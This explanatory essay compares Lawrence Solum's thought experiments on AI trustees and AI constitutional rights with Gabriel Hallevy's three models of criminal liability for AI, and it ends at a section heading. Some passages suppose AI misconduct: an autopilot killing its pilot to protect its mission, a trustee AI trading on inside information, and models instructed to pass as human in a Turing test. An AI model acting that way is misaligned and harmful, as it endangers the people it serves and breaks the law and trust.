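# Lawrence Solum's "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" (1992) and Gabriel Hallevy's theory of criminal liability for AI

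## Legal persons, guilty minds and the aims of the two authors

Lawrence Solum and Gabriel Hallevy are law professors who asked, eighteen years apart, whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could have a legal standing of its own. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Solum imagined one AI that manages a trust and another that claims rights under the US Constitution. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for offences in which an AI plays a part. Under one of them, the AI itself is guilty. Hallevy cites Solum's essay, but how far he can be read as applying Solum's idea to criminal law depends on what the two men meant by a few terms and what each was trying to do.

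Solum, now at the University of Virginia, taught at Loyola Law School in California when his essay came out. Hallevy teaches at Ono Academic College in Israel. His *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, a note in a Syracuse University law journal, covers robots, partly in the same sentences as the 2010 article. He develops the theory at length in two books, *When Robots Kill* (2013) and *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015). The 2010 article has an authorised Turkish translation, *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018).

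### What a legal person is

In everyday English a person is a human being, but lawyers also use the word in a technical sense. Solum takes his definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, who wrote in *The Nature and Sources of the Law*, first published in 1909, that a person is "a subject of legal rights and duties". The definition requires neither a body nor a mind. Solum concludes that whether an entity should be a legal person is mostly a question of whether the law can and should give it a set of rights and duties. The set differs from one kind of person to another. A corporation cannot marry, but it can own property, sue and be sued, as legal persons usually can.

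Corporations and government bodies are the familiar non-human legal persons. Solum, following Gray, gives more unusual ones. Roman law treated temples as holders of rights, and medieval law did the same for church buildings. In admiralty, the law of shipping, a claimant can bring a case against the ship itself, and the court can find the ship "guilty". Solum also mentions an Indian case from the 1920s in which an appeal court appointed a lawyer to represent a family idol in a dispute over who should keep it.

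Gray was uneasy about imposing legal duties on a ship, which can neither understand a duty nor act on it. Solum answers in a footnote that making a tree liable for the damage its falling branches do would lead someone to have it trimmed. Gray also held that a corporation is reducible to relations among the people who own and run it, and that calling anything a "person" was a fiction unless it had "intelligence" and "will". Solum adopts those two terms because they cover much of what philosophers dispute about AI. His trustee scenario is about intelligence, in the sense of competence at complex tasks, while his constitutional scenario is about something like will, which he explains as intentionality and consciousness.

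A moral person is a being that has moral worth of its own and can deserve praise or blame. A legal person is not necessarily a moral person, and Solum warns against inferring moral claims from legal ones. American corporations have constitutional rights to free speech, due process and equal protection, but it does not follow that they have equivalent moral rights. Similarly, a friend may have a moral claim to hear the truth but no legal right to it. Neither kind of right entails the other, although the reasons for granting a legal right may also bear on whether a moral right exists.

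He is writing only about rights there, but the same caution seems to apply to blame. A court could let an AI hold property, or even find it "guilty" in the way it finds a ship guilty, without deciding whether the AI deserved anything.

### The two elements of a crime

A criminal court ordinarily requires more to convict a defendant than an admiralty court requires to hold a ship liable. The prosecutor must prove an external element, the *actus reus*, which is the act or omission along with any result or circumstances the offence requires. The prosecutor must also prove a mental element, the *mens rea*, such as intent, knowledge or negligence. Suppose a woman leaves a café with another customer's umbrella. Taking property that belongs to someone else is the actus reus of theft. If she knows the umbrella isn't hers and means to keep it, she also has the mens rea. If she honestly thinks it is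 her own, she lacks the mens rea and has not committed theft. If she plans to take it but never does, she has the mens rea without the actus reus.

Hallevy ranks the mental element by level. The highest level is knowledge, and some offences also require intent. Negligence, judged against the conduct of a reasonable person, ranks lower, as does strict liability, where the prosecutor need not prove fault. Much of his theory depends on the claim that once both elements of an offence are present, criminal liability requires no further quality in the offender, whether human, corporation or AI.

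Hallevy illustrates this with two animals. A spider can act, but on his view its bite is no crime because it lacks mens rea, not because it isn't human. A parrot can repeat a defamatory remark, but without the mental element that a defamation case would need. An AI that satisfied both the act and the mental element would therefore be liable, whether or not it was a moral person. The difficult question is then whether a machine can know or intend anything.

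### Intentionality, the Turing Test and the Chinese Room

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. The term is broader than the lawyer's "intent", because beliefs and desires have this property as well as intentions. Solum describes it as "the ability to process meanings". It matters for criminal law because the umbrella thief's knowledge is about an umbrella and its owner. If no machine can have states that are about anything, no machine can have the knowledge that a prosecutor would need to prove.

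In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, on any subject, without knowing which is which. Both try to pass for the human. The machine succeeds if a series of questioners mistake it for the human about half the time, as often as they choose correctly. For Solum, the advantage of the Turing Test is that nobody has to define "thinking" first. Turing believed the test was hard enough that anything that passed it would have to count as intelligent.

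The American philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. The person receives Chinese writing, looks up the characters by their shapes, and follows the rules to send other characters out. Readers outside are sure that the person understands Chinese, but the person understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer program also works only on the formal shape of its symbols, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding. Solum lists more than two dozen published replies to Searle but takes no side at that point in the essay.

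### What each author wanted

Solum thought the debate over whether AI was possible was in danger of stalling because each side relied on intuitions that the other did not share. He hoped legal questions would help, for two reasons. First, law is practical. A judge who has to decide whether an AI may serve as a trustee must ask what difference it would make to anyone if the machine lacked "real" understanding. Solum called this asking for the "cash value" of an argument, and he hypothesized that only some of the philosophical objections had any. His second reason, which he admitted was more controversial, was that the law contains practical judgments accumulated over long experience. A view about AI that looks persuasive on its own can conflict with the assumptions behind many other legal decisions, and imagining a court case can reveal the conflict.

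Solum makes modest claims for his method. He concedes in a footnote that the essay is not enough to confirm the hypothesis, and he hopes only to have shown that legal examples clarify what the philosophical arguments imply. In the trustee scenario he asks what the law should do about a machine that did not exist, but he does not propose legislation. He wrote that the whole question was "only theoretical". Programs at the time checked spelling and grammar, and a chess computer called Deep Thought had given the world's second-best human player a hard game. He thought no existing program had the capacities that would justify a court in taking the question seriously.

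Solum did not claim to be the first to raise the question of legal personhood for AIs. He credits Christopher Stone, the legal scholar who asked in 1972 whether trees should have standing, meaning the right to bring a case to court. A footnote in Stone's essay asked the same about computers. Solum says that Stone returned to robots in a 1987 book, *Earth and Other Ethics*, and also discussed the criminal liability of AIs there. If so, Stone had written about Hallevy's subject five years before Solum's essay, which matters in judging whether Solum was Hallevy's precursor.

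Hallevy had a more practical aim. In the abstract of his 2010 article, he says he is looking for "a legal solution to the problem of the criminal liability" of AI entities. He describes AI as already dangerous and already in use in industry, medicine and the armed forces. He argues that people fear it largely because the law, particularly criminal law, does not apply to it. He adds that people once feared corporations for a similar reason, and that this fear subsided after corporations became subject to criminal law. He gives this history in a couple of sentences, and it is closer to an analogy than to evidence. Because he wants a scheme that courts could use, he also considers how anyone could fine or imprison an AI.

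Hallevy discusses the philosophical debate only briefly. He notes that critics call a "thinking machine" a contradiction in terms, and then adopts the AI researcher Roger Schank's list of five features of an intelligent entity: it can communicate, knows something about itself, knows something about the world, pursues goals and has some creativity. Creativity here means only trying something else when the first attempt fails. A fly keeps hitting the same window pane, whereas a robot with AI would try the door. Hallevy says that most AI entities have all five features by definition. Searle would not have accepted that a machine knows anything merely because it runs the right program, and Solum still treated the matter as open in 1992.

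### The death at Akashi

Solum's cases are imaginary, but Hallevy opens his article with a real death. He writes that a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory killed a 37-year-old worker in 1981. In his account, the robot wrongly identified the man as a threat to its mission and calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into an adjacent machine. It struck him with its hydraulic arm, killed him instantly and resumed its duties. In the Turkish version, Hallevy then asks who will answer for this cold-blooded and premeditated killing. His footnotes cite one source for the story, a 2009 article on robot safety by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun.

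The worker was Kenji Urada, and the factory belonged to Kawasaki Heavy Industries. Other accounts of his death mention no threat or calculation. The journalist Tom Hale writes in *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* (2024) that Urada was checking a faulty robot, had leapt over a safety fence and reportedly switched the machine on by accident. Three US government safety researchers, Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), summarised four deaths in Japan in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*. In the first, a repairman climbed over a safety fence while a robot was operational, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine. They do not name him, though the details fit Urada's death. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, also cited a 1981 accident in which a mechanic died between a robot and a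 processing machine, and it attributed most robot accidents to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), from the Japanese labour ministry's own safety institute, is a source closer to the event. It describes a worker who found a fault in a machine that ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two, made his adjustment and switched the link on again. The robot's arm, waiting behind him, extended fully and crushed him against the machine. The report gives no names, so this may or may not be Urada, but it shows how such an accident happens without any decision by the robot.

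These accounts differ over whether the robot was already operational when the man crossed the fence or whether he started it himself, but none of them describes the robot assessing him. It probably could not have done so. Kawaguchi and colleagues, writing the year after Urada's death, recommended that robots should in future detect approaching people and act safely, which suggests that factory robots of the time generally did not. The robot may have malfunctioned, since robot faults and human causes were about equally common in the 18 near-accidents that Kawaguchi's team tabulated. But a malfunction would not amount to mens rea.

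Hallevy kept the story in *When Robots Kill*, in a passage that Hale calls sensational, and others have repeated it from the book. Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) repeats the line about eliminating the threat and credits it to Hallevy, but mentions no other version.

The robot at Akashi committed no crime by Hallevy's own test, because nothing in the other accounts amounts to knowledge or intent on its part. His theory does not depend on this example, because he argues that an AI is liable if it satisfies both elements of an offence. But the example does not support his suggestion that such a machine had already killed someone in 1981. Courts already had a remedy for deaths caused by ordinary industrial robots. Robert Williams, a Ford worker in Michigan, died in 1979 when a robotic arm struck him from behind. His family sued the manufacturer for failing to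 install adequate safety devices and won $10 million.

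## Solum's two thought experiments: the AI trustee and the AI that claims constitutional rights

Robert Williams's family could sue the robotic arm's manufacturer, which had money to pay, so no one had to ask whether the arm was a legal person. Solum invented two cases in which the law has to decide the status of the AI itself.

Solum's first case concerns a trust, in which one person (the settlor) gives property to another (the trustee) to manage for a third (the beneficiary). A woman might leave shares to her brother as trustee, instructing him to pay the dividends to her son for life and then give the shares to her granddaughter. The brother holds legal title to the shares but may not treat them as his own. If he manages them carelessly, he must compensate the trust for any loss.

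### From assistant to trustee

Solum imagined the human trustee's role shrinking in three stages. In the first, a program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. It places orders for shares, pays the beneficiaries, files the tax returns and changes the payments when it receives notice of a death. The human still decides how to invest and checks the program's work.

At stage two, programs have become better investors than people. Settlors begin to instruct their trustees to follow the program's advice, perhaps because trusts do worse when the human overrules it. One person can now look after thousands of trusts, signing what the program prepares and collecting a fee. At first she deals with lawsuits herself, but in time the program learns to spot a letter that threatens legal action and draft a letter to the trust's lawyers.

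Trustees ordinarily may not delegate the running of a trust to someone else, but Solum thought stage two would probably be lawful, since a settlor can waive that rule and the program is an instrument, not another person. American lawyers now face a version of the question. *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, a Louisiana Law Review article, examines whether the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law on how trustees should invest, lets them delegate to AI.

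In the third stage, a settlor names the program itself as trustee instead of a human. The settlor may want to save the human trustee's fee, or may fear that a human would embezzle the money or lose it by overruling the program. Solum assumes for now that a corporation owns the hardware and software, because letting the AI own them would presuppose that it was already a legal person.

The law of the time let human beings, governments and corporations serve as trustees. A trustee therefore did not have to be human, but corporations have human directors, and no court had considered whether a program could be a trustee. Solum first asked whether the AI could do the job. He assumed it could invest soundly, make payments and notice a death, then considered two reasons why that might not be enough.

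### Paying for mistakes

One objection to an AI trustee is that it has no money to compensate the trust if it invests carelessly. Solum answers that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. If it could insure itself at a reasonable cost, it could, for practical purposes, take on both the duty and the liability. The beneficiaries would get their money, which is the main purpose of holding a careless trustee liable.

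Solum does not say who would pay the insurance premiums. The AI could not buy a policy in its own name unless the law already allowed it to make contracts, a difficulty he notes about hiring a lawyer but not about insurance. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* (2016), which Moussa and Windle wrote as law students at Georgetown, goes through both thought experiments again and mentions a legal arrangement that might help. Under Roman law, a slave could have a *peculium*, a limited right to hold property and make contracts, which let him run a business without his master's control or liability. An AI with a similar right could own capital and buy its own insurance.

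However, insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. Solum discussed punishment at some length without deciding which theory was right.

### The Russian bonds

The other reason is that a trustee has to exercise judgment, which a program that follows rules may lack. Solum takes his main example from the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a standard summary of American trust law. A settlor directs the trustee to invest in Imperial Russian government bonds, but Russia repudiates the bonds after a revolution. A court will tell the trustee not to buy them, whatever the terms of the trust say, because buying them would defeat its purpose. Solum imagines a program that keeps buying the bonds at bargain prices.

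A settlor could write broader terms, such as letting the AI buy shares on any major exchange, but nobody can foresee everything. The terms could instead end the trust or bring in a human whenever the AI could not continue. That works only if the AI can detect important changes, and the program that kept buying Russian bonds could not.

The remaining possibility is that the AI itself notices that a market has closed, looks for other investments and changes its method of choosing them. This would require solving what AI researchers call the frame problem, roughly the difficulty of giving a machine enough common sense to see which facts matter when circumstances change. Solum did not expect machines to have that ability soon, but he thought any machine that passed the Turing Test would have it, since a questioner could check for it by asking about the Russian bonds.

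Fairness requires judgment too. If the son in the earlier example fell ill and needed more income, the trustee could switch to investments that pay more now and grow less, but that would leave less for the granddaughter. Trust law requires the trustee to be impartial between them, and no formula gives the right answer. A settlor can avoid the problem by naming only one beneficiary or by ruling out such changes in advance, but an AI as capable as a human trustee would need some sense of fairness.

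Solum's last example is a lawsuit, in which the trustee has to decide when to settle and whether the lawyers are running up unnecessary fees. Solum points out that human trustees often make these decisions badly. A less able AI could follow its lawyers' advice, or a human could take over until the case was finished. The trust could also end automatically as soon as someone sued, though the beneficiaries would then have no way to enforce their rights.

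### The backup human

These workarounds suit an AI that can run only simple trusts. When Solum wrote, the law had no separate category for trustees of simple trusts. Anyone who could serve as trustee of a simple trust could also serve as trustee of the most complicated one, so at least some AIs would have to qualify as general-purpose trustees before any AI could legally serve. A general-purpose trustee must at a minimum be able to respond to new situations, judge fairly and make the decisions a client must make in a lawsuit.

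Solum also considered changing the law to allow AIs to serve as limited-purpose trustees, which would handle only trusts that called for little discretion. They might cost less than human trustees and be less likely to steal. But he would not let an AI serve if it had to abandon the trust whenever an unexpected lawsuit arrived, so a human would have to be in reserve.

One objection is that the human who makes the difficult decisions is the real trustee, because making them is what being a trustee means. Solum replies that legal concepts have no essence apart from the purposes people use them for. A more practical objection is that someone has to make those decisions, and the AI cannot. Solum answers that an AI might run thousands of trusts and call on a human for only a few of them, or for none. It would be odd to say that the real trustee of the others was an unidentified person who had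 never had anything to do with them. If a human did step in, people would say something like "The AI was the trustee until June 7, then a human took over."

Solum compares the AI to a friend of the settlor who runs a simple trust on the understanding that someone else will take over if there is serious trouble. If no trouble comes, nobody would deny that the friend was the trustee. The comparison supports calling the AI a trustee, but the friend would probably recognise trouble when it came, and it is doubtful that the AI would.

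Lawyers still disagree about stage three. McGuireWoods' *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025), a law firm's podcast summary, describes an AI trustee trained on the settlor's wishes to decide as the settlor would have. Brown (2025), in *Trusts & Trustees*, rejects AI trustees and would confine AI to operational work because discretion and judgment are so central to a trustee's role. That would keep AI at about stage one, based on the objection that gave Solum the most trouble.

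Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that prevent courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Since a trustee has to be a legal person, the statutes would seem to rule out an AI trustee in either state, however competent it was.

### The AI that sues for its freedom

The second thought experiment is set further in the future. Solum imagines a world where people discuss the traffic with their car's autopilot and argue points of law with their research software. AIs manage factories, serve as trustees and write best-selling romance novels. One of them claims that it is a person and that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States, forbids anyone from owning it. A lawyer sues the AI's owner on its behalf.

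Solum asks whether an AI should have constitutional rights for its own sake. He sets aside arguments based on the benefit to people, which would easily justify some rights. Free speech for AIs, for example, might give humans more useful information. He considers three objections: AIs are not human, they lack something essential to a person, and they are property.

The Constitution does not clearly limit its protection to humans, since it also covers corporations. Solum does not rely on this, because a corporation's rights may only stand in for those of its shareholders. He also considers the philosophical objection that the idea of a person is tied to human life. He answers that people have only ever met human persons, and that the idea could change if they dealt every day with AIs that had many human qualities.

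A blunter opponent might say that humans should refuse rights to AIs simply because refusing serves human interests. Solum thinks this resembles a slave owner's reasoning, but he concedes that his intuition does not answer someone who thinks morality applies only among humans. He takes less seriously the fear that AIs with legal rights might take over. His answer, that we should not create AIs if they would be that dangerous, is little help once they exist.

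### What an AI might lack

Solum considers six versions of the objection that an AI lacks something essential to personhood: a soul, consciousness, intentionality, feelings, interests or free will. In each version, a person must have the quality, no AI could have it, and an AI that seemed to have it would only be simulating it.

Solum argues that courts should not decide an AI's claim to constitutional rights by asking whether it has a soul, because in a society with many religions they should give reasons that citizens of different beliefs can accept. He makes a similar argument about whether an AI has interests. If a good life means good meals, sport and raising children, an AI cannot have one, but it might claim to enjoy knowledge, play and friendship. People disagree too deeply about the good life for a court to decide the case on one account of it.

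Solum leaves it to science to settle whether feelings depend on hormones that no computer has or are a kind of computation. On free will, he argues that human actions have causes too, and that an action is free if it comes about in the right way, through conscious reasoning. An AI's actions could come about that way. Someone might build an AI with a remote control marked "Obey". But if a person had such a device in the brain, that person would have lost an important capacity, and nobody would conclude that other people were not persons. Solum also suspects that judges and juries would have little patience with the Chinese Room argument against AI intentionality if they were used to treating AIs as things that know and believe.

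Consciousness matters to the lawsuit because rights protect a being that has ends of its own. If an AI cannot experience its life as good or bad, Solum sees no reason to give it constitutional rights for its own sake. He does not know whether an AI could have such experiences. Only brains have produced consciousness so far, which counts against computers being able to, but if neurons can produce it, perhaps transistors can too.

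Solum then imagines the trial. The AI testifies that it is conscious, assuming the court accepts it as a witness rather than an exhibit. The owner's lawyer says that it is a machine and cannot be aware of what is happening to it. The AI's lawyer replies that it acts and talks as people do. The owner's lawyer responds that appearances can deceive and that the AI is a zombie, which behaves as if it were aware but has no conscious experience. The AI's lawyer answers that the same doubt applies to anyone's neighbour, because nobody can directly observe another person's consciousness and everyone has to infer it from what others do and say.

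Solum thinks the jury could decide either way, and that much would depend on the jurors' experience of AIs outside the courtroom. The Turing Test might come up, with Searle and the philosopher Daniel Dennett as opposing expert witnesses, but Solum considers it too much of a parlour game to be the legal test.

Solum does not think behaviour alone can settle the matter. Suppose scientists had a well-supported theory of how consciousness arises and found that someone had programmed an AI to produce only the outward signs of consciousness. That would be a good reason to deny that the AI was conscious, however convincing it seemed. But if an AI's behaviour and underlying processes both resembled those of a human mind, there would be very good reason to treat it as a person.

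### Makers and owners

The property objection comes from the philosopher John Locke, who argued that people own themselves, and therefore own their labour and what they make with it. By this argument, people would own the AIs they make, even if those AIs were persons.

Solum points out that the same reasoning would make children the property of their parents. Locke faced this problem when he argued against Robert Filmer, who held that Adam had absolute authority over his children because he had fathered them. Locke answered that God, not the father, gives a child life. He allowed that anyone who could make a living creature and put a soul into it might have some claim to destroy it, and an AI's maker might seem to be such a person.

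Solum replies, without appealing to God, that most people believe children are free even if their parents literally made them. Being artificial does not make an AI property either, because an exact copy of a human being built from raw chemicals would not be a slave. Whether an AI is property therefore depends on whether it is a person, and the argument from ownership adds nothing. Even if AIs did begin as property, their owners could free them, and the law could give them some rights in the meantime.

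### What he concluded

Solum argues that whether an AI could be a trustee depends on whether it can do the job, and that asking about its inner mental life is not useful there. Whether it should have constitutional rights for its own sake does depend on its mental life. The evidence for that would have to come from people's experience with AIs and from the best theories of how the human mind works. In 1992 there were no very capable AIs and no well-confirmed theories of the mind, so he left the question of rights open.

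Moussa and Windle keep Solum's division and judge that computers are much closer to competence than to consciousness. But they also describe him as explaining why AIs should not have constitutional rights. He was examining objections to such rights, and he accepted none of them as a reason to rule the rights out in advance.

The requirement of good faith complicates Solum's result for trustees. He notes that courts usually accept a trustee's choice between beneficiaries if the trustee made it in good faith, and good faith is ordinarily a state of mind. A court could perhaps judge an AI's good faith from its conduct, for example by checking whether it had favoured one beneficiary without a reason. Solum does not discuss this, and the problem suggests that trust law would need some adjustment before courts could ignore an AI's mental life altogether.

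### A machine that passes

Solum said that an AI that passed the Turing Test would be more than good enough to serve as a general-purpose trustee. He cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that an AI would pass between 2020 and 2070, and one did early in that period. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each questioner had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a human and an AI at the same time on a split screen.

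The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online, and the analysis covers 1,023 games. Some of the language models received only some background information and an instruction to convince the questioner that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5.

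| System | Taken for the human, 5-minute games | Taken for the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% | not tested |

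Anything above 50% means questioners chose the machine more often than the real person. A smaller experiment in Finnish, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), also found judges close to chance. Over 36 games, 47% of their final verdicts were right and 44% were wrong.

These results do not show that GPT-4.5 could run a trust. Solum argued that a questioner could expose a machine that had no sensible answer by asking about the Russian bonds or about fairness. But Jones and Bergen's questioners made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The experiment therefore did not measure any of Solum's three requirements for a general-purpose trustee: coping with new circumstances, judging fairly between beneficiaries, and making decisions in a lawsuit.

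The scores do not seem to follow competence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which could not have administered even the simplest trust. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when it received a persona, which presumably did not make it better at investing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Solum did have in mind a strong version of the test, with questions on any topic, and a determined questioner with more time could come closer to that. But even a perfect answer about the bonds would not show whether the AI would notice the revolution unprompted, because the questioner points it out and asks what to do. A trustee has to notice it without being asked, perhaps after years in which nothing went wrong.

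The experiment also weakens the argument of the AI's lawyer in the imagined freedom suit. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify the machine, and Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models learned from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love. A neighbour's talk about feelings is evidence of consciousness partly because it has no other obvious explanation. Since training on human writing is an obvious explanation for a language model's talk about feelings, the court would need to know much more about what was happening inside the model.

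## Guilt and punishment: where Hallevy agrees with Solum and where he departs

Most crimes require proof of a state of mind, so a prosecutor who charged an AI with a crime would face much the same difficulty as the AI's lawyer in Solum's freedom suit. Hallevy thinks a prosecutor could prove an AI's state of mind, because he defines knowledge and intent so that a machine can have both. But two of his three models are mainly about the guilt of the people behind the machine.

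### Three models of liability

In the model Hallevy calls "perpetration via another", the robot is an innocent agent, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal. For example, a programmer writes software for a robot and places the robot in a factory, where it burns the building down at night when nobody is there. The robot sets the fire, but the programmer is guilty of arson. Hallevy applies the same model to a user who orders a household robot to attack anyone who comes in, and compares this to setting a dog on a trespasser.

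Solum comes close to the same idea in a footnote about a brain implant that lets someone else control a person's actions. He says the law would not hold the person with the implant liable for what it caused, unless perhaps they had agreed to the implant and should have foreseen the result.

Hallevy applies the "natural-probable-consequence" model when an AI commits an offence nobody planned, a case the innocent agent model does not fit. For example, a military pilot switches on an autopilot, sees a storm ahead and tries to return to base. The program treats the return as a threat to the mission and cuts off the pilot's air supply or fires the ejector seat, killing the pilot. Nobody wanted the death, but a reasonable programmer might have foreseen it. If so, the programmer is guilty of negligent killing, provided the legal system has such an offence.

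Hallevy is harsher on a programmer who builds a robot to rob a bank but does not plan for it to kill anyone. If the robot kills someone who resists, the programmer is liable for the death as if it had been deliberate. Hallevy borrows this rule from the law on accomplices, who can be liable for crimes that follow naturally from their plan.

Under the third model, direct liability, the AI itself is guilty if it satisfies both elements of the offence. Hallevy requires nothing more of any offender. The autopilot could be guilty alongside its programmer, unless it was an innocent agent. Convicting the AI does not excuse the human, and an AI can be guilty even if another AI programmed it.

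### What a machine can know and intend

Hallevy finds the external element of a crime easy to establish for an AI. If an AI moves a hydraulic arm and hits a bystander, it has performed the act that assault requires. If it has a duty to act and does nothing, that is an omission.

Hallevy defines knowledge as receiving factual data through the senses and understanding it. Many AI systems have cameras, microphones or touch sensors that send data to a processor for analysis. He says this analysis parallels what the human brain does with information from the eyes and ears. Specific intent is the aim that something should happen. In murder, the aim is that a particular person should die. An AI can have an aim or be programmed to pursue one, and Hallevy counts either as intent.

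Hallevy accepts that machines may not be able to feel love, hatred or jealousy, but he says few offences require feelings. Racist hate crimes do, so an AI could not commit them, but he sees no such obstacle for other crimes.

The weak point in Hallevy's definition of knowledge is the word "understanding". Few people would deny that a machine can receive data, but Searle denied that processing data amounts to understanding it, and Hallevy answers only that the two are not very different. Solum mentions a thermostat, which acts as if it "knows" the room is too cold, although nobody really thinks it has beliefs. Because a thermostat has a target, by Hallevy's definition it seems to intend the room to be warm. It also has a sensor, but whether it knows that the room is cold depends on what counts as understanding, and Hallevy offers no test for that.

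Hallevy's claim that the two elements are enough also has to account for young children and some mentally ill people, whom the law excuses even when they have done the forbidden act. He replies that children are excused because they cannot tell that what they did was wrong, whereas most AI algorithms can analyse what is permitted and what is forbidden. He cites a 2008 paper about a simulator for controlling wheeled robots, but a program can keep a robot out of a forbidden area without grasping that it would be wrong to enter. Hallevy does allow for defences, suggesting that a malfunctioning AI might have something like an insanity defence and that a computer virus might affect an AI much as alcohol affects a person.

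### Solum on the guilty mind

Solum discusses criminal law when he considers an objection to giving AIs rights. If AIs lack intentionality, they presumably cannot commit crimes or owe legal duties, so it might seem unfair for them to claim rights. He answers that infants and insane people have some constitutional rights without the usual liabilities. He also treats the traditional test for insanity, whether the accused knew right from wrong, as a test of the capacity for intentionality.

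Solum and Hallevy therefore require much the same thing of a guilty machine, but Hallevy looks for it by going through the elements of the offence, while Solum relies on everyday experience, as he does in the freedom suit. He thinks people who say that the AI driving their car "knows all the good shortcuts" would find it natural to talk that way about an AI in court. He also thinks judges and jurors would start out sceptical, and that nobody would be convinced by an AI whose behaviour was no more complex than a thermostat's.

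Solum had in mind an AI trying to prove that it has beliefs. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor would instead have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the AI knew what it was doing, and the AI's own lawyer would be the one citing Searle. Solum notes that people treat their cats as if they had beliefs and desires. Since people don't prosecute cats, everyday ways of speaking seem weak evidence for a conviction.

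Solum also suggests that courts might sentence errant AIs to "reprogramming" as a way around their lack of intentionality. Reprogramming would apply to a machine that could not be guilty, so it is closer to repair than to punishment, even though it sounds like one of Hallevy's punishments.

### Punishing a program

Solum's essay considers punishment as an objection to the AI trustee. The law could punish every kind of legal person that could serve as a trustee, but he points out that it had not always punished trustees for theft. Under the old common law, a trustee who took the trust's property was not guilty of larceny, because the trustee already held legal title to it. Modern statutes make this a crime.

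Whether the objection succeeds depends on what punishment is for. If the purpose is deterrence, Solum thinks the objection fails because the program he imagines cannot steal, which is a reason to prefer it to a human trustee.

Desert is harder to apply. Solum thinks only human beings, or perhaps all moral persons, can deserve punishment, and that it makes little sense to say that a program for running trusts does. He adds that this may still give a clear answer, which is not to punish the program. He reaches a similar result for the view that punishment should teach people that a trustee's duties are serious. He cannot see what anyone would learn from punishing a program, and he asks whether "turning the program off" would even count as punishment.

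In a footnote, Solum also asks whether an AI can have moral duties at all. On one view, duties exist because people feel tempted to do wrong, so a program that cannot feel temptation has no duty to resist it. Solum does not commit to this view, since it would mean that God has no duties either. But he wonders whether the law should create a separate category for systems with human abilities but not human moral psychology.

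Hallevy does say what would count as punishing an AI. For each penalty, he asks what it fundamentally means for a human, how it would affect an AI, and what practical measure would have the same meaning.

| Penalty | What it means for a human | Hallevy's version for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Loss of life | Deleting the software |
| Prison | Loss of freedom | Taking the AI out of use for a fixed period |
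| Suspended sentence | The threat of prison after another offence | The same entry in the legal records |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the public | Compulsory work for the public |
| Fine | Loss of money or property | Payment if the AI owns anything, otherwise work |

Deletion is the most convincing of these, because Hallevy justifies it mainly as a way to prevent further crimes, and deleted software cannot commit any. The others resemble penalties more in form than in effect. Prison is a hardship because people want to be free. Hallevy describes an AI's freedom as being able to do its job, such as taking part in surgery, but if the AI does not mind being idle, the loss falls on the hospital that goes without it. A suspended sentence works by threatening the offender with prison, so entering one in a register has no effect on an AI that does not care about prison. A factory robot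 on community service would do the same kind of work as before, but for someone else's benefit.

### An AI that trades on inside information

Solum assumes that his program cannot steal, but he qualifies this in a footnote. Someone could program an AI to steal, and a sufficiently intelligent one might commit a crime on its own initiative. He imagines the trustee program discovering that it can get inside information from other AIs, which could break federal securities law.

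Suppose a trustee AI learns from a drug company's AI that a trial has failed, and sells the trust's shares in the company before the result is public. Hallevy would first look for a human culprit. If the AI's owner built it to collect secrets, the owner is guilty and the AI is an innocent agent. If the owner only told it to get the best returns, the owner may have been negligent, but criminal insider trading generally requires more than negligence.

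The AI itself sold the shares, which is the act, and it aimed to avoid a loss. The prosecutor would also have to show that it knew the trial result was confidential. On Hallevy's definition, it probably knew if it checked whether the news was public, found that it was not and hurried to sell, but it did not know if it treated the message as just another useful number. If the AI were convicted, a court could suspend it from trading or delete it, but could not fairly take a fine from the trust's money, which is there for the beneficiaries.

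Solum does not say whether the AI would be guilty. This AI can offend, so his reason for setting deterrence aside no longer applies, and he would have to ask whether the threat of punishment could influence it. Whether it deserved punishment would still depend on whether it was a moral person. But a court might not need to settle either question, because some measures do not require a finding of guilt. Solum notes that courts can already remove a careless trustee or reduce its pay, and someone could reprogram the AI to stop it from doing the same thing again.

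### The comparison with corporations

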